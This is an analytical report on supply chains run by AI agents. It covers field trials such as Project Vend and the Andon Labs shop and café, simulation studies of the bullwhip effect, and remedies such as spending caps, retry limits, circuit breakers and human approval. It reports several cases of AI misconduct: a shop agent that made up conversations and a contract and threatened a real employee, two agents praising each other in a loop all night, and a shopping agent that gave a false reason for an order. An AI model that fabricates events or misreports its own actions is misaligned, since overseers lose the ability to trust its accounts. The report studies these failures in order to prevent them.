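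One episode looks more like a case of one error leading to others. The agent invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal only after inventing a meeting that explained everything as an April Fool's joke. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, but Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, and nobody reran the conversation without the first invention.

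The December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent a constant view of what it had paid for its stock and instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes, but it changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so their separate effects are uncertain. The agent also could not pay for anything without a person, so the trial provides little evidence about whether an agent with its own payment card would order too much.

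Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent based on the same model. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had been messaging each other all night. Each agent answered the other's praise with more praise, until they were discussing "eternal transcendence". In one message, an agent celebrated nearly 13 hours of work that had brought in $527 and an "infinite pipeline" of business. This is the clearest loop in the project because each agent's output was the other's input, with almost no delay, and no customer or supplier interrupted them with contrary facts. Anthropic eventually stopped it with firmer prompts. The company does not say how much the conversations cost.

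The manager was also a weak check on the shopkeeper's generosity. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots.

### A shop and a café in 2026

Andon Labs gave its agents more freedom in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés where people do the physical work but make none of the decisions. A lead agent runs each business, and other agents under it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

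At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent named Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Less than two weeks after the store opened, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported mistakes in staff schedules and "large unnecessary orders". Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that the surplus included candles.

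An agent named Mona has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of both purchases. The baristas put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". An Associated Press story reposted by Financial Radars also reports orders of 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. The agent ordered far too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadline on others, when the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

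Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the ordering problems probably come from the agent's limited context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of this window, the agent loses track of it. If he is right, this is the closest real-world match to a neglected supply line, and the harness causes it as much as the model does.

The published evidence includes no record of the agent's orders, so it doesn't settle the matter. The 6,000 napkins might have come from several forgotten orders or from a single bad one. Forgetting earlier orders can't explain the eggs, which the agent ordered because it had not taken in what the kitchen could cook. The bread shortages came from missed deadlines. Although the bread supply looks like an oscillation between too much and too little, no one has reported that the agent caused the shortages by overcorrecting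 for a surplus.

The café had sold a little over $5,700 worth of food and drink by the time of *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, and less than $5,000 remained of its budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off opening costs, so it's unclear how much the unwanted stock contributed to the spending. Andon Labs also has no identical café with a human manager for comparison, and a human might have misjudged some of the first orders too.

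### Seventy-two eggs

An agent can make a purchasing error without a closed loop. *AI Agent Can’t Explain* (Landymore, November 2026) reports that an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs after giving his AI agent a photo of a shopping list. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in his online basket. When Smith asked why, it suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. He replied that the list had no such line, and the agent conceded that it had no reason for the order.

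The mistake did not grow. The agent placed one order and made no further decision based on the result, so no delay or gain was involved. Counting the supply line or ordering less often would not have prevented the mistake. A loop could have formed if the agent had restocked the fridge every week without a record of what it had bought. A person reviewing the basket could have caught the error, but according to the agent, Smith had completed the purchase himself.

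## Tests of remedies that change what an agent knows or how it decides

The café agent in Stockholm may have forgotten its earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. A register of pending actions, kept outside the model, would address this directly. It would list each order from when the agent places it until the goods arrive, and the harness could include the list in every prompt.

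### Counting the supply line

A register needs protection against duplicates. If a program sends an order, gets no reply and sends it again, the supplier can't tell whether it has one order or two unless both messages carry the same identifier. If they do, the supplier fills the order once and ignores the repeat. This would keep the supplier from filling accidental repeats, like the five clicks on a frozen page. It wouldn't help when an agent forgets an order and places a new one, because the new order gets a new identifier. The beer game can't test this remedy, since each tier places only one order a week.

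Someone also has to check the register against reality. At the printer company Lexmark, a planner typed each week's toner figures into a spreadsheet by hand, although software could have imported them, because this helped the planner catch errors. Disney, Hoshiko and colleagues give an example in *Removing bullwhip from Lexmark's toner operations*. If two kinds of toner left on the same truck and the records showed that only one had arrived, the planner knew the records were wrong. An automated agent needs a similar check, or it will keep counting a lost delivery as on its way.

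Simple software can make good use of such figures. Jiang and colleagues also ran their beer game with a fixed formula, which calculated each order by setting a target from recent average demand and subtracting the stock on hand and the goods already on their way. Unlike the teams of language models, the formula produced no statistically significant amplification (p = 0.37), though its cap on each order may have helped.

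Showing a language model the same figures helps less reliably. Long and colleagues gave agents their supply line, or their inventory position (stock plus supply line, minus backlog). They report that this kind of information brought limited benefits and often made the bullwhip effect worse. They publish no numerical results for these tests, so the size of the harm is unknown. The result for inventory position is more surprising, because that number already includes the whole supply line.

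One possible explanation is that the agents compared the new number with the wrong target. The corner shop wants 100 cartons on the shelf and 60 on their way, so its inventory position should be 160. An agent that compares 160 with its shelf target of 100 sees a surplus of 60 and orders nothing. If it makes this mistake only in some weeks, the extra information makes its orders more erratic.

A model may also fail to use the information it receives. Zhang and colleagues tested language models in a game where a manufacturer knows more about future demand than its supplier. The manufacturer sends a forecast, and the supplier decides how much capacity to build. When a small Llama model played both roles, the manufacturer's forecasts contained useful information, but the supplier did not adjust its capacity in response. It is probably safer to have code subtract the supply line before passing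 anything to the model.

### Sharing customer demand

If every tier can see what customers buy, upstream agents no longer have to forecast from distorted orders. Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2004) analyse this remedy in *The impact of information enrichment on the Bullwhip effect in supply chains*, for chains in which shops share their till data. In Chen and colleagues' model, sharing customer demand data removes most of the amplification along the chain.

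Long and colleagues tested it with an "orchestrator", an agent that could see the whole chain and passed on selected information but made no decisions. In one version, the orchestrator sent every tier the current week's customer demand. The table shows the average costs over 20 weeks.

| Model | No sharing | Current demand shared | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | −18% |
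| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | −25% |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | −7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | −38% |

The smaller savings could be due to chance. If each average comes from 30 runs and costs varied as much as they did in the 25-week games, the saving is about 1.7 times its standard error for GPT-5 mini and about 1.1 times for the Qwen model, both below the usual threshold of 2. GPT-4o mini's saving is much too large to be chance, because its costs differed little between runs. All four models improved, which is further evidence for the remedy.

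In another version, the orchestrator added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how volatile demand had been. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, to 2,171, below the student average. The stronger models did worse than they had with current demand alone. Long and colleagues don't give the stronger models' costs for this version, so the extra information may have been harmful or just less helpful.

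They suggest that it distracted the stronger models. Another possible explanation is the game's demand pattern. Demand jumps once and then stays steady, but for several weeks after the jump, a five-week history still shows a rise and a high volatility figure. A model that treats the rise as a trend, or the volatility as a reason to hold more safety stock, will order too much.

Sharing customer demand with every agent should keep errors from growing as they move up the supply chain, though each agent will still make its own. In Long and colleagues' linear model, if every tier forecasts from customer demand instead of incoming orders, each agent still passes on the errors of the agent it supplies but no longer enlarges them. In the four-tier example with errors of variance 1, the variance these errors add at tier four falls from at least 56 to 8.

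Sharing stock levels has produced less consistent results with students, and in *AIM-Bench* one model's apparent improvement came from copying its partners. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, sharing steadied all four kinds of uniform team. For GPT-5, it mostly prevented the worst cases, since the mean order variance fell from 31 to 14 while the median hardly changed. Sharing also removed the harm from upgrading a single upstream agent.

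Jiang and colleagues' agents saw the whole chain's stock and had instructions to act in the chain's interest, and demand in their game had no lasting jump that the agents could misread. These differences may explain why their result seems to contradict Long and colleagues' finding that inventory data often did harm.

### Closing only part of the gap

Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003) prove in *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect* that an order-up-to rule, which closes the whole gap at once, always amplifies variation in demand when the agent updates its target with any of three common forecasting methods. They propose ordering the forecast plus a fraction of the gap, which is Sterman's rule with β = 1 and α below 1.

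They tested it with α = 0.25, a delay of three periods and a slowly changing forecast. When demand was random, the variance of orders was 0.42 times that of demand. Chen and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of 2.44 for an order-up-to rule with the same forecast. On real daily shipments of a consumer product, the ratio with smoothing was about 0.75.

However, the smoothed rule responds more slowly. If demand rises permanently by 10 units a period, the order-up-to rule immediately raises orders to 15.6 units above their old level. Under the smoothed rule, orders peak seven periods later, at 13.6 units above the old level. Stock falls further in the meantime and takes considerably longer to recover.

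The agent also needs more safety stock. When demand is random around a known mean, Disney and colleagues give exact formulas for both sides of the trade-off, which in the notation used so far are

bullwhip ratio = α/(2 − α)

variance of stock ÷ variance of demand = d + 1 + (1 − α)²/(α(2 − α))

Safety stock grows with the standard deviation of stock, so the last column of the table uses the square root of the second formula. The delay is three periods.

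| Share of gap closed, α | Bullwhip ratio | Stock variance ÷ demand variance | Extra safety stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 5.29 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 8.26 | 44% |

Closing half the gap removes two-thirds of the variance in orders and requires 4% more safety stock, a worthwhile trade-off for most suppliers. The trade-off is less favorable when deliveries are fast. With d = 0, closing a quarter of the gap requires 51% more safety stock, compared with 15% when deliveries are slower, because the agent held so little safety stock to begin with.

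When demand in one period depends on demand in the last, smoothing orders can require even less extra stock. *Taming the bullwhip effect whilst watching customer service* (Disney, Farasyn and colleagues, 2006) finds that smoothing sometimes needs slightly more safety stock and sometimes less. It also points out that the benefit and the cost fall on different companies. A shop that smooths its orders pays for the extra stock, while its supplier saves on overtime and idle capacity. An agent that minimizes only the shop's costs has no reason to smooth, unless the supplier offers something in return, such as faster deliveries.

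The field evidence comes from Lexmark, which began using the smoothed rule for toner production in 2011. The factory's bullwhip ratio fell from 5.4 to 0.94, and the variance of its stock fell from 27.3 times that of demand to 2.15 times. Both could fall at once because the old system was far worse than the trade-off between them requires.

Other changes also contributed to the improvement, however. Lexmark changed its forecasts, and a year earlier its assembly plants had begun to work at a steadier pace, which smoothed the demand for toner. Disney and colleagues compared three sets of figures for one toner: the orders the spreadsheet recommended, the plan the planner approved, and what the factory made. The approved plan varied more than the recommendations, and production varied more than the plan. Part of the bullwhip effect returned in late 2012. So an agent with a smooth rule can still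 face swings that arise when others carry out its decisions.

A language-model agent could use this rule if the model chose only the target and code calculated the order. This would also limit the damage when the model sets targets inconsistently. If the target contains random errors of variance σ², an order-up-to rule adds 2σ² to the variance of orders. The smoothed rule adds 2α²σ²/(2 − α), which is about 0.07σ² when α is 0.25, or 96% less. Neither Long and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested this arrangement, so the benefit for real models is only predicted from the formula.

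### Taking a vote

Long and colleagues sampled 10 or 100 answers for each order and used the most common one. The differences between runs stayed about as large as before, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median answer worked no better. With 100 answers per order, a 25-week game takes 10,000 model calls instead of 100.

Long and colleagues argue that more answers just repeat the same faulty reasoning. This explains why voting doesn't make the orders good, but not why they still differ between runs, since a model that always made the same mistake would order the same amount every time. Amplification along the chain doesn't explain this variation either. In the linear model, cutting the variance of each agent's errors by nine-tenths cuts the resulting variance at every tier by nine-tenths, a drop that should be visible in the plots.

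Voting probably failed to make the individual orders consistent between runs. Suppose the model orders 8 cases in 35% of its answers and 12 cases in 33%, with the rest scattered. In a vote of 100 answers, 12 still beats 8 nearly four times in ten. One run may then order 8 and another 12, and from the next week on the agents face different stocks and backlogs. Voting helps when one answer is clearly more common than the others, as in an arithmetic problem, but it helps less when the model's answers are split almost evenly between two policies.

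Taking the mean of the answers would avoid the problem of near-ties, and the mean of 100 independent answers has a hundredth of the variance of one answer. It wouldn't correct errors all the answers share, such as ignoring the supply line. Long and colleagues don't report trying it.

### Training the agents together or separately

Long and colleagues then trained the small Qwen model on simulated beer games. In each round of training, the program played a batch of games and compared the cost that followed each decision with the costs that followed the same tier's decisions in the same week of the other games. It then adjusted the model to make decisions that led to lower costs more likely. Demand in training was random, and its average changed from game to game. The test used the game's standard jump in demand.

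All four tiers shared one model during training, so experience at the factory also changed how the retailer ordered. After training, a separate copy ran each tier and saw only that tier's information. The table shows the results of 30 test games of 25 weeks each.

| | Before training | After pooled training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cost | 1,585 | 952 |
| Worst run | 2,847 | 1,353 |
| Standard deviation as share of mean | 26% | 13% |

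Even the worst run after training cost less than the average run before it, and the plots of weekly orders showed almost no differences between runs. Long and colleagues also note that no order reached 100 cases, but this is weaker evidence of stability because customers in the game never want more than 8.

In a second experiment, Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each tier on that tier's own costs. Average costs, which appear only in a chart, were clearly higher than with the untrained model. They conclude that training works only if the agents learn from the costs of the whole chain, which would be a serious obstacle for companies that keep their costs secret.

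Their results don't establish this. They tried four ways of scoring decisions in the pooled training. The best one, which produced the figures in the table, scored each decision by the later costs of the tier that made it, so both experiments rewarded agents for lowering their own costs. The main difference was that the pooled model learned from all four tiers, while each separate model had only a quarter of that experience. Companies might get much of the benefit without revealing their real costs by training a shared model on pooled simulations, but nobody has tested that.

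The study also doesn't compare the trained model with a fixed formula. The model's average cost was about 15% of the average student team's. Sterman's simulated team, which used a formula and no language model, spent about 10% of what his human teams did. The two games differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a company should try the formula before it pays for training.

### Agents that collaborate

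Letting one agent order for several companies, an obvious remedy if separate decisions cause the trouble, often did worse than a fixed ordering rule without AI in one simulation. Dhar (2025), in *The Collaboration Paradox*, simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer over 150 days. In the collaborative version, the manufacturer's agent placed a single order for itself and the retailer. This version often met less than 5% of customer demand, compared with about 12% for the fixed rule. The manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the retailer's shelves stayed empty.

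The fault was in hand-written code, although Dhar presents this as a warning about how collaborating AI agents behave. The retailer had stopped placing orders, and the program had no step that sent goods to it. Language models played almost no part in these decisions. In the later experiment on responses to a disruption, the software looked up a ready-made strategy in a short text, and an ordinary program extracted the numbers from it. The fixed rule was also a very poor benchmark, since it left 88% of demand unmet.

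The corrected version sent stock on to the retailer and met all demand during a simulated transport delay. It also used different stock targets, and Dhar ran it only once for each of three responses to the delay, so the effect of collaboration is unclear. Still, the earlier failure shows that when one agent takes over another's ordering, it also has to take over the deliveries that those orders used to trigger.

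Companies may be unwilling to share data with a whole supply chain but willing to share it with one partner. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared no sharing, full sharing and sharing between one pair of neighbours. Four copies of the same model (DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B or Llama 3.1-8B) played 32 games of 20 periods under each condition. Sharing significantly reduced order variance in every case, and the study concludes that the benefits of sharing within one pair are comparable to those of full sharing.

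That conclusion goes further than the published evidence, which doesn't include the size of the reductions. Two remedies can both have a significant effect even when one works far better than the other. The differences between models are clearer. DeepSeek ordered more steadily than Qwen, and Qwen more steadily than Llama, under all five conditions.

The researchers also replaced the two agents that shared information in a Llama chain with DeepSeek or Qwen agents. Order variance fell to about the level of an all-Qwen chain. An earlier version of *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* adds that stronger agents improve results only up to a limit. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, by contrast, one stronger agent upstream made a chain perform worse when its agents did not share information. The Llama chain may have improved because two neighbours were upgraded instead of one, because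 they shared information, or because the model they replaced was weak.

### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they would steady a loop run by language-model agents.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence from theory, people or companies | Evidence from language-model agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Code counts the supply line and closes part of the gap | Proofs, and large gains at Lexmark | No direct test |
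| 2 | Every tier sees current customer demand | Proofs | Lower average costs for four models in one study |
| 3 | Pooled training | Some trained agents of other kinds still amplified | Large gains for one small model |
| 4 | Tiers share stock levels, fully or in pairs | Mixed results with students | Steadier orders in two studies, harm in another |
| 5 | The prompt shows the agent's own supply line | People often ignored it | Often harmful, but without published figures |
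| 6 | Voting, or training each tier separately | – | No gain from voting; higher costs after separate training |

Putting an untested arrangement first is debatable, but code would apply the proven rule whichever model is used, while every other remedy in the table relies on the model to use information well or learn the right habit. The model could still choose bad targets. Long and colleagues' game with constant demand would be an easy way to test the arrangement. If the model sets the target, code closes a quarter of the gap, and the target errors are independent from week to week, the variance between runs in the retailer's orders should fall by about 96%, according to the formula.

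## Tests of limits on the size and timing of actions

Even if code calculates every order, a model that chooses a bad target will order the wrong amount. A firm limit on the agent's actions contains such mistakes without changing how the model decides, so it also works with models a company can't retrain. But software has to enforce the limit, and no software did so at Knight Capital.

### Spending caps in the beer game

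In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order it couldn't afford. The table shows average costs over 20 weeks. In the last column, the agents could also see current customer demand.

| Model | No cap | Cap | Change | Cap and shared demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | −25% | 1,596 |
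| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | −41% | 1,063 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | −39% | – |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 708 | −3% | 652 |

The three large savings are unlikely to be due to chance. Even GPT-5 mini's saving is about 2.4 times its standard error, if each average comes from 30 runs and costs varied as much as in the 25-week games. The Qwen model's 3% saving could easily be due to chance. Once GPT-5 mini had a cap, showing it customer demand hardly lowered its costs further, perhaps because both remedies prevent the same excessive orders.

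In the 25-week game, Long and colleagues limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. The Qwen model's average cost fell by 22%, to about 1,240, and its worst run cost 45% less. The standard deviation of its costs fell from 26% to 12% of the mean. Pooled training made the model about as consistent and cut its costs further, but requires access to its weights. Adding the spending limit to the trained model improved results only slightly.

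The same model saved 3% in one game and 22% in the other, possibly because a cap on total spending has no effect until the agent has used most of its budget. By then the swings are also largest. But Long and colleagues give the cap's size only for the longer game, so the two caps may have differed.

Customers order 184 cases over the 25 weeks. If a case costs one unit of budget, the cap allows each agent 368 cases, and an agent could order 200 of them in one week. A limit on each order would prevent that, but it wouldn't correct the agent's rule. For the corner shop's forgetful agent, blocking any order above 30 cartons halves the swing, from 60–180 cartons to 60–120, but the swing never stops.

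### When demand outgrows the cap

Long and colleagues could set the cap at twice customer demand because they knew what demand would be. They acknowledge that choosing a limit is harder when demand is uncertain. A loose limit gives little protection, and a tight one can stop an agent from responding to a real change.

Suppose a planner expects customers to keep buying 4 cases a week for 25 weeks, or 100 cases in total, and caps the agent's total orders at 200. In week 5, demand jumps to 12 cases a week and stays there. An agent that orders exactly what customers buy can order only 4 cases in week 20 and none after that. Once the last deliveries have arrived, its backlog grows by 12 cases a week. Its supplier sees orders fall to zero and may cut its own orders, although customers want three times as much as before.

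A cap on order size can cause shortages when demand rises. If customers start buying 35 cartons of milk a day and the agent can order only 30, the shelf loses 5 cartons a day until it is empty. Even a cap slightly above demand slows recovery, because only the cartons ordered beyond daily sales refill the shelf. With a cap of 30 cartons a day and sales of 28, replacing 20 missing cartons takes ten days.

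The cap could instead follow demand, for example by limiting each order to twice the average of the last four weeks' sales. But an item that stays out of stock has no sales, so its cap would eventually fall to zero and stop the agent from restocking it. If the shop records unfilled requests, the cap can be based on what customers ask for, which avoids this problem. In either case, an agent that also sets prices could raise its own cap by cutting prices. It therefore seems safer to let the agent ask a person for a higher cap than to let the cap rise automatically.

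### Nothing new until something finishes

Factories often limit unfinished work rather than spending. In a kanban system, which Toyota developed, each container of parts carries a card, and a workstation may fill a new container only when a card comes back from a used one. CONWIP (constant work in progress) uses one set of cards for a whole production line, so a new job starts only when another leaves the line. Under such a rule, the diner could have only one dinner on order at a time.

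This kind of limit can correct the corner shop's agent. Suppose software allows the shop at most 160 cartons on the shelf and on order together. On the evening of the shortage, the shop has 80 on the shelf and 40 on their way, so the agent can order 40 more. The next evening it tries to order another 40, but the limit allows only 20, the number customers bought that day. From then on, it orders the same amounts as the agent that counts its supply line, because the software counts the outstanding orders that the agent still leaves out.

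The limit also caps the flow of goods at the limit divided by the delivery time. With a limit of 160 cartons and a three-day delivery, the shop can sell about 53 a day. If deliveries slow to ten days, it can sell only 16 a day, fewer than its customers want. The agent can't respond by placing phantom orders, which is good for the supplier, but the shop loses sales until someone raises the limit.

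The same rule could apply to a queue of tasks for software agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical system in which a small fault makes agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks until computing resources run short. A limit of ten open subtasks would stop this buildup, and the system could still finish 120 an hour if it worked on all ten at once and each took five minutes.

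The main difficulty is subtasks that never finish, because ten of them would block the queue. A time limit frees their places, but the system must cancel a slow subtask before reusing its place. If it only assumes the subtask has failed and starts a replacement while the first is still running, it repeats the diner's mistake of acting again before the first action has taken effect. The case for using this rule with language-model agents rests on such arithmetic, not on trials.

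### Smaller or staggered batches

Ordering smaller amounts more often also limits the size of each action, but it can be expensive. Suppose the corner shop pays $10 for each delivery and 5 cents a day to store a carton. If it orders every five days, deliveries cost $2 a day on average, and it holds about 40 extra cartons, which cost another $2 a day to store. If it orders every day, it needs no extra cartons but pays $10 a day for deliveries.

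Staggering the orders costs much less, because each shop keeps its five-day cycle and only the day changes. In the earlier example of ten agents that ordered together, choosing the days at random removed about nine-tenths of the variance in their total orders. Spacing the orders evenly works better still, but random days need no coordinator, so they are practical for agents that belong to different companies.

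Amazon uses a similar method for scheduled computing jobs. According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, customers' servers often sent requests in the first seconds of a minute, or just after midnight for daily jobs. After Amazon worked with customers to spread these requests out, its systems did the same work with less server capacity, though the article gives no figure. Amazon gives each machine a time offset that looks random but never changes, so if two jobs collide, they collide the same way every time, which makes the cause easier to find.

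A fixed offset may not be enough if agents affect each other's timing. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) describes simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which network devices that started out of step gradually began sending messages together. Floyd and Jacobson's remedy was to keep adding randomness. An agent that starts at a fixed clock time can't drift in this way, but one that starts an hour after its last job finished can, for example if a shared service makes several agents wait and then releases them all at once.

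### Waiting before another try

Backoff spaces out a program's retries, and its random part, called jitter, keeps many programs from retrying at the same moment. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the settings that Amazon's cloud business builds into its programming tools, in a 2026 version that users have to switch on until it becomes the default. When a request fails, the software takes these steps:

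1. It gives up if a retry can't help, for instance because the user lacks permission.
2. It gives up if it has already made three attempts.
3. It checks a balance that starts at 500 tokens. A retry costs 14 tokens, or 5 if the service refused the request to limit traffic. If too few tokens remain, it gives up.
4. It picks a random wait between zero and a maximum, then tries again. The maximum starts at 50 milliseconds, or one second after a refusal to limit traffic, and doubles with each retry up to 20 seconds.

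A request that succeeds on the first attempt adds one token to the balance, up to the maximum of 500. A retry that succeeds returns the tokens it used.

In a complete outage, a program can make 35 retries before its tokens run out. This limit could have ended the retry storm in the earlier example. Once the clients ran out of tokens, the load would fall from 3,200 requests a second to 800, which the service can handle, so its queue would shrink.

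According to AWS, the token balance starts to drain at a failure rate of about 22% for ordinary faults. That figure fits a service where every attempt has the same chance of failing. If certain requests fail on all three attempts, the balance starts to drain when they make up only about 3.4% of the total, because each uses 28 tokens and each successful request returns one.

During a long overload, the token limit matters more than the wait between retries. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) simulated such an overload with a very large number of clients and found that backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic from retries. Backoff only postponed the retries, while new clients kept arriving with no information about the overload. It worked well when a limited number of clients each waited for one request to finish before sending the next. A single agent that waits for each tool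 call is a client of this second type, but a coordinator that starts a new agent for every task is more like the first group.

Such a coordinator also weakens the token limit, which usually applies to each client separately. If every new agent starts with a new client, it gets another 500 tokens. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) found this problem in a simulation that divided the same number of requests among 10, 100 or 1,000 clients. With many clients, each used its tokens too slowly for the limit to have much effect. A shared balance would solve this, but the clients would have to communicate with each other.

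Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. Amazon Builders' Library describes a request that passes through five layers, each trying three times. The database at the bottom can receive 3⁵, or 243, times its normal load. Amazon therefore generally retries in only one layer.

A language model can add another layer of retries without anyone planning it. If the software reports an error after three attempts, the model may call the tool again. Velida points out in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* that these retries are expensive because each one sends the whole conversation back to the model. In Velida's health-data agent, failed tools return a short, clear error so that the model can tell the user the data is unavailable and move on. Moving on still depends on the model's judgement, so a limit on repeated tool calls would be a useful addition.

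### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops requests altogether when too many fail. It usually works like this:

1. While the breaker is closed, requests pass through and the software tracks the share that fail.
2. If that share passes a threshold, the breaker opens and every new request fails immediately.
3. After a set time, the breaker lets a trial request through. If it succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the breaker stays open.

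Velida uses a Microsoft library whose breaker opens by default when 10% of requests fail within 30 seconds. This protects an overloaded service but also blocks the other 90% of requests, which might have succeeded. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, breakers are also difficult to test, because the system behaves in two different ways, and they can considerably lengthen recovery.

Brooker simulated a milder circuit breaker that blocks retries but lets first attempts through. With 100 clients, breakers began to open at about half the intended failure rate, because each client estimated that rate from its own small sample. With 1,000 clients, they opened even more readily. The token limit had the opposite fault, so neither method works perfectly when many small agents each see only a little of the traffic. Because the simulated service failed at random regardless of load, the simulation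 measures how much extra work each method causes, but not whether it would end a retry storm.

A circuit breaker on a purchasing agent might stop all orders once a day's total passes three times the usual amount. This would contain runaway ordering, but stopping isn't always safe. A broker loses some business when its order router halts, but a pharmacy may run out of medicine if its ordering agent stops. For inventory orders, it may be better to fall back on a fixed formula or repeat last week's order until somebody has checked the agent.

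### Cool-downs for server scaling

Software that adds servers to a busy website faces the same delay as a shop, because new servers take time to start. A cool-down makes it wait after each change:

1. Compare the number of running servers with the number needed.
2. Add or remove the difference.
3. Make no further change until the cool-down ends, then compare again.

Suppose a site has 10 servers and needs 14, and a new server takes three minutes to start. Software that checks every minute and ignores servers that are still starting will count the same shortage three times and add 12 servers instead of 4. With a three-minute cool-down, it adds 4 and waits until they are running before checking again. In the stability formula, this reduces d from 2 to 0, which raises the limit on α from 0.618 to 2.

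If the cool-down is too short, some of the problem returns. With a two-minute cool-down, the software adds 4 servers twice. A long cool-down makes the software slow to respond to new demand. If the site needs 20 servers one minute after the first change, software with a three-minute cool-down will wait two more minutes to request them. Counting the servers that are still starting avoids both problems, so a cool-down is most useful when that number is unavailable.

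Operators can also set different waits for adding and removing capacity, since a shortage usually does more harm than a surplus. By default, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many servers, removes capacity only after five minutes of lower load but adds it without such a wait.

### Waiting for a person

A person who approves orders can catch an absurd one, such as 6,000 napkins for a small café, more easily than one that merely repeats an earlier order. The corner shop's forgetful agent starts its swings with three orders of 40 cartons, and each looks reasonable when the shelf is 20 short. A reviewer would notice the mistake only if the request also showed the cartons already on their way.

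Approval also adds delay. If goods take one period to arrive and a reviewer takes two more to approve each order, d rises from 1 to 3. The table shows how large α can be before the agent's corrections cause growing or endless swings.

| What the agent counts | Limit without approval (d = 1) | Limit with approval (d = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the stock | 1 | 0.445 |
| Stock and approved orders | 2 | 0.618 |
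| Stock, approved orders and requests awaiting approval | 2 | 2 |

An agent that ignores its supply line and closes half the gap each period becomes unstable when the company adds the approval step. The step doesn't change the stability limit for an agent that counts everything it has asked for, although its stock takes longer to recover.

The middle row shows an easy mistake to make. If the purchasing database lists an order only after approval, the agent can't see its requests that are awaiting approval and submits them again. This makes even an order-up-to rule (α = 1), which was stable before, unstable. The register of pending actions should therefore include requests as soon as the agent makes them, and remove any that the reviewer rejects.

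Companies can avoid most of the delay by reviewing only unusual orders. If a shop normally buys 20 cartons a day, an order of 25 could go through at once while one of 60 waits. Reviewers with fewer orders to check are also more likely to check them carefully. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion article on security, argues that a human reviewer becomes a weakness rather than a control when an agent processes thousands of data points a second. Approving all orders in one daily session can also create a new problem, because the agents' orders then reach the supplier together.

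### What official guidance recommends

Six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States wrote the *Careful adoption* guidance. It recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) then called for explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution, and for ways to halt an agent.

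OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security advice, lists cascading failures among the ten main risks for AI agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines this risk as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. OWASP's remedies, as Velida quotes them, include slowing or pausing agents when something unusual happens and having people check high-risk outputs before they go further.

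These are recommendations, not test results. The six agencies don't say how low a rate limit should be or how long an approval may take, and their advice is mainly about security, where an attacker may be steering the agent. Their list doesn't include the spending cap that Long and colleagues tested on four models, though a cap fits their general advice to limit the resources an agent can use. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against company policy. Project Vend gives some reason to doubt this approach, since its manager agent was a weak check on the shopkeeper.

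More broadly, the agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks, expanding an agent's freedom in stages and favouring actions that people can reverse. Free cancellation lets a purchasing agent reverse its own excess orders, but it also encourages the inflated orders that Lee and colleagues describe.
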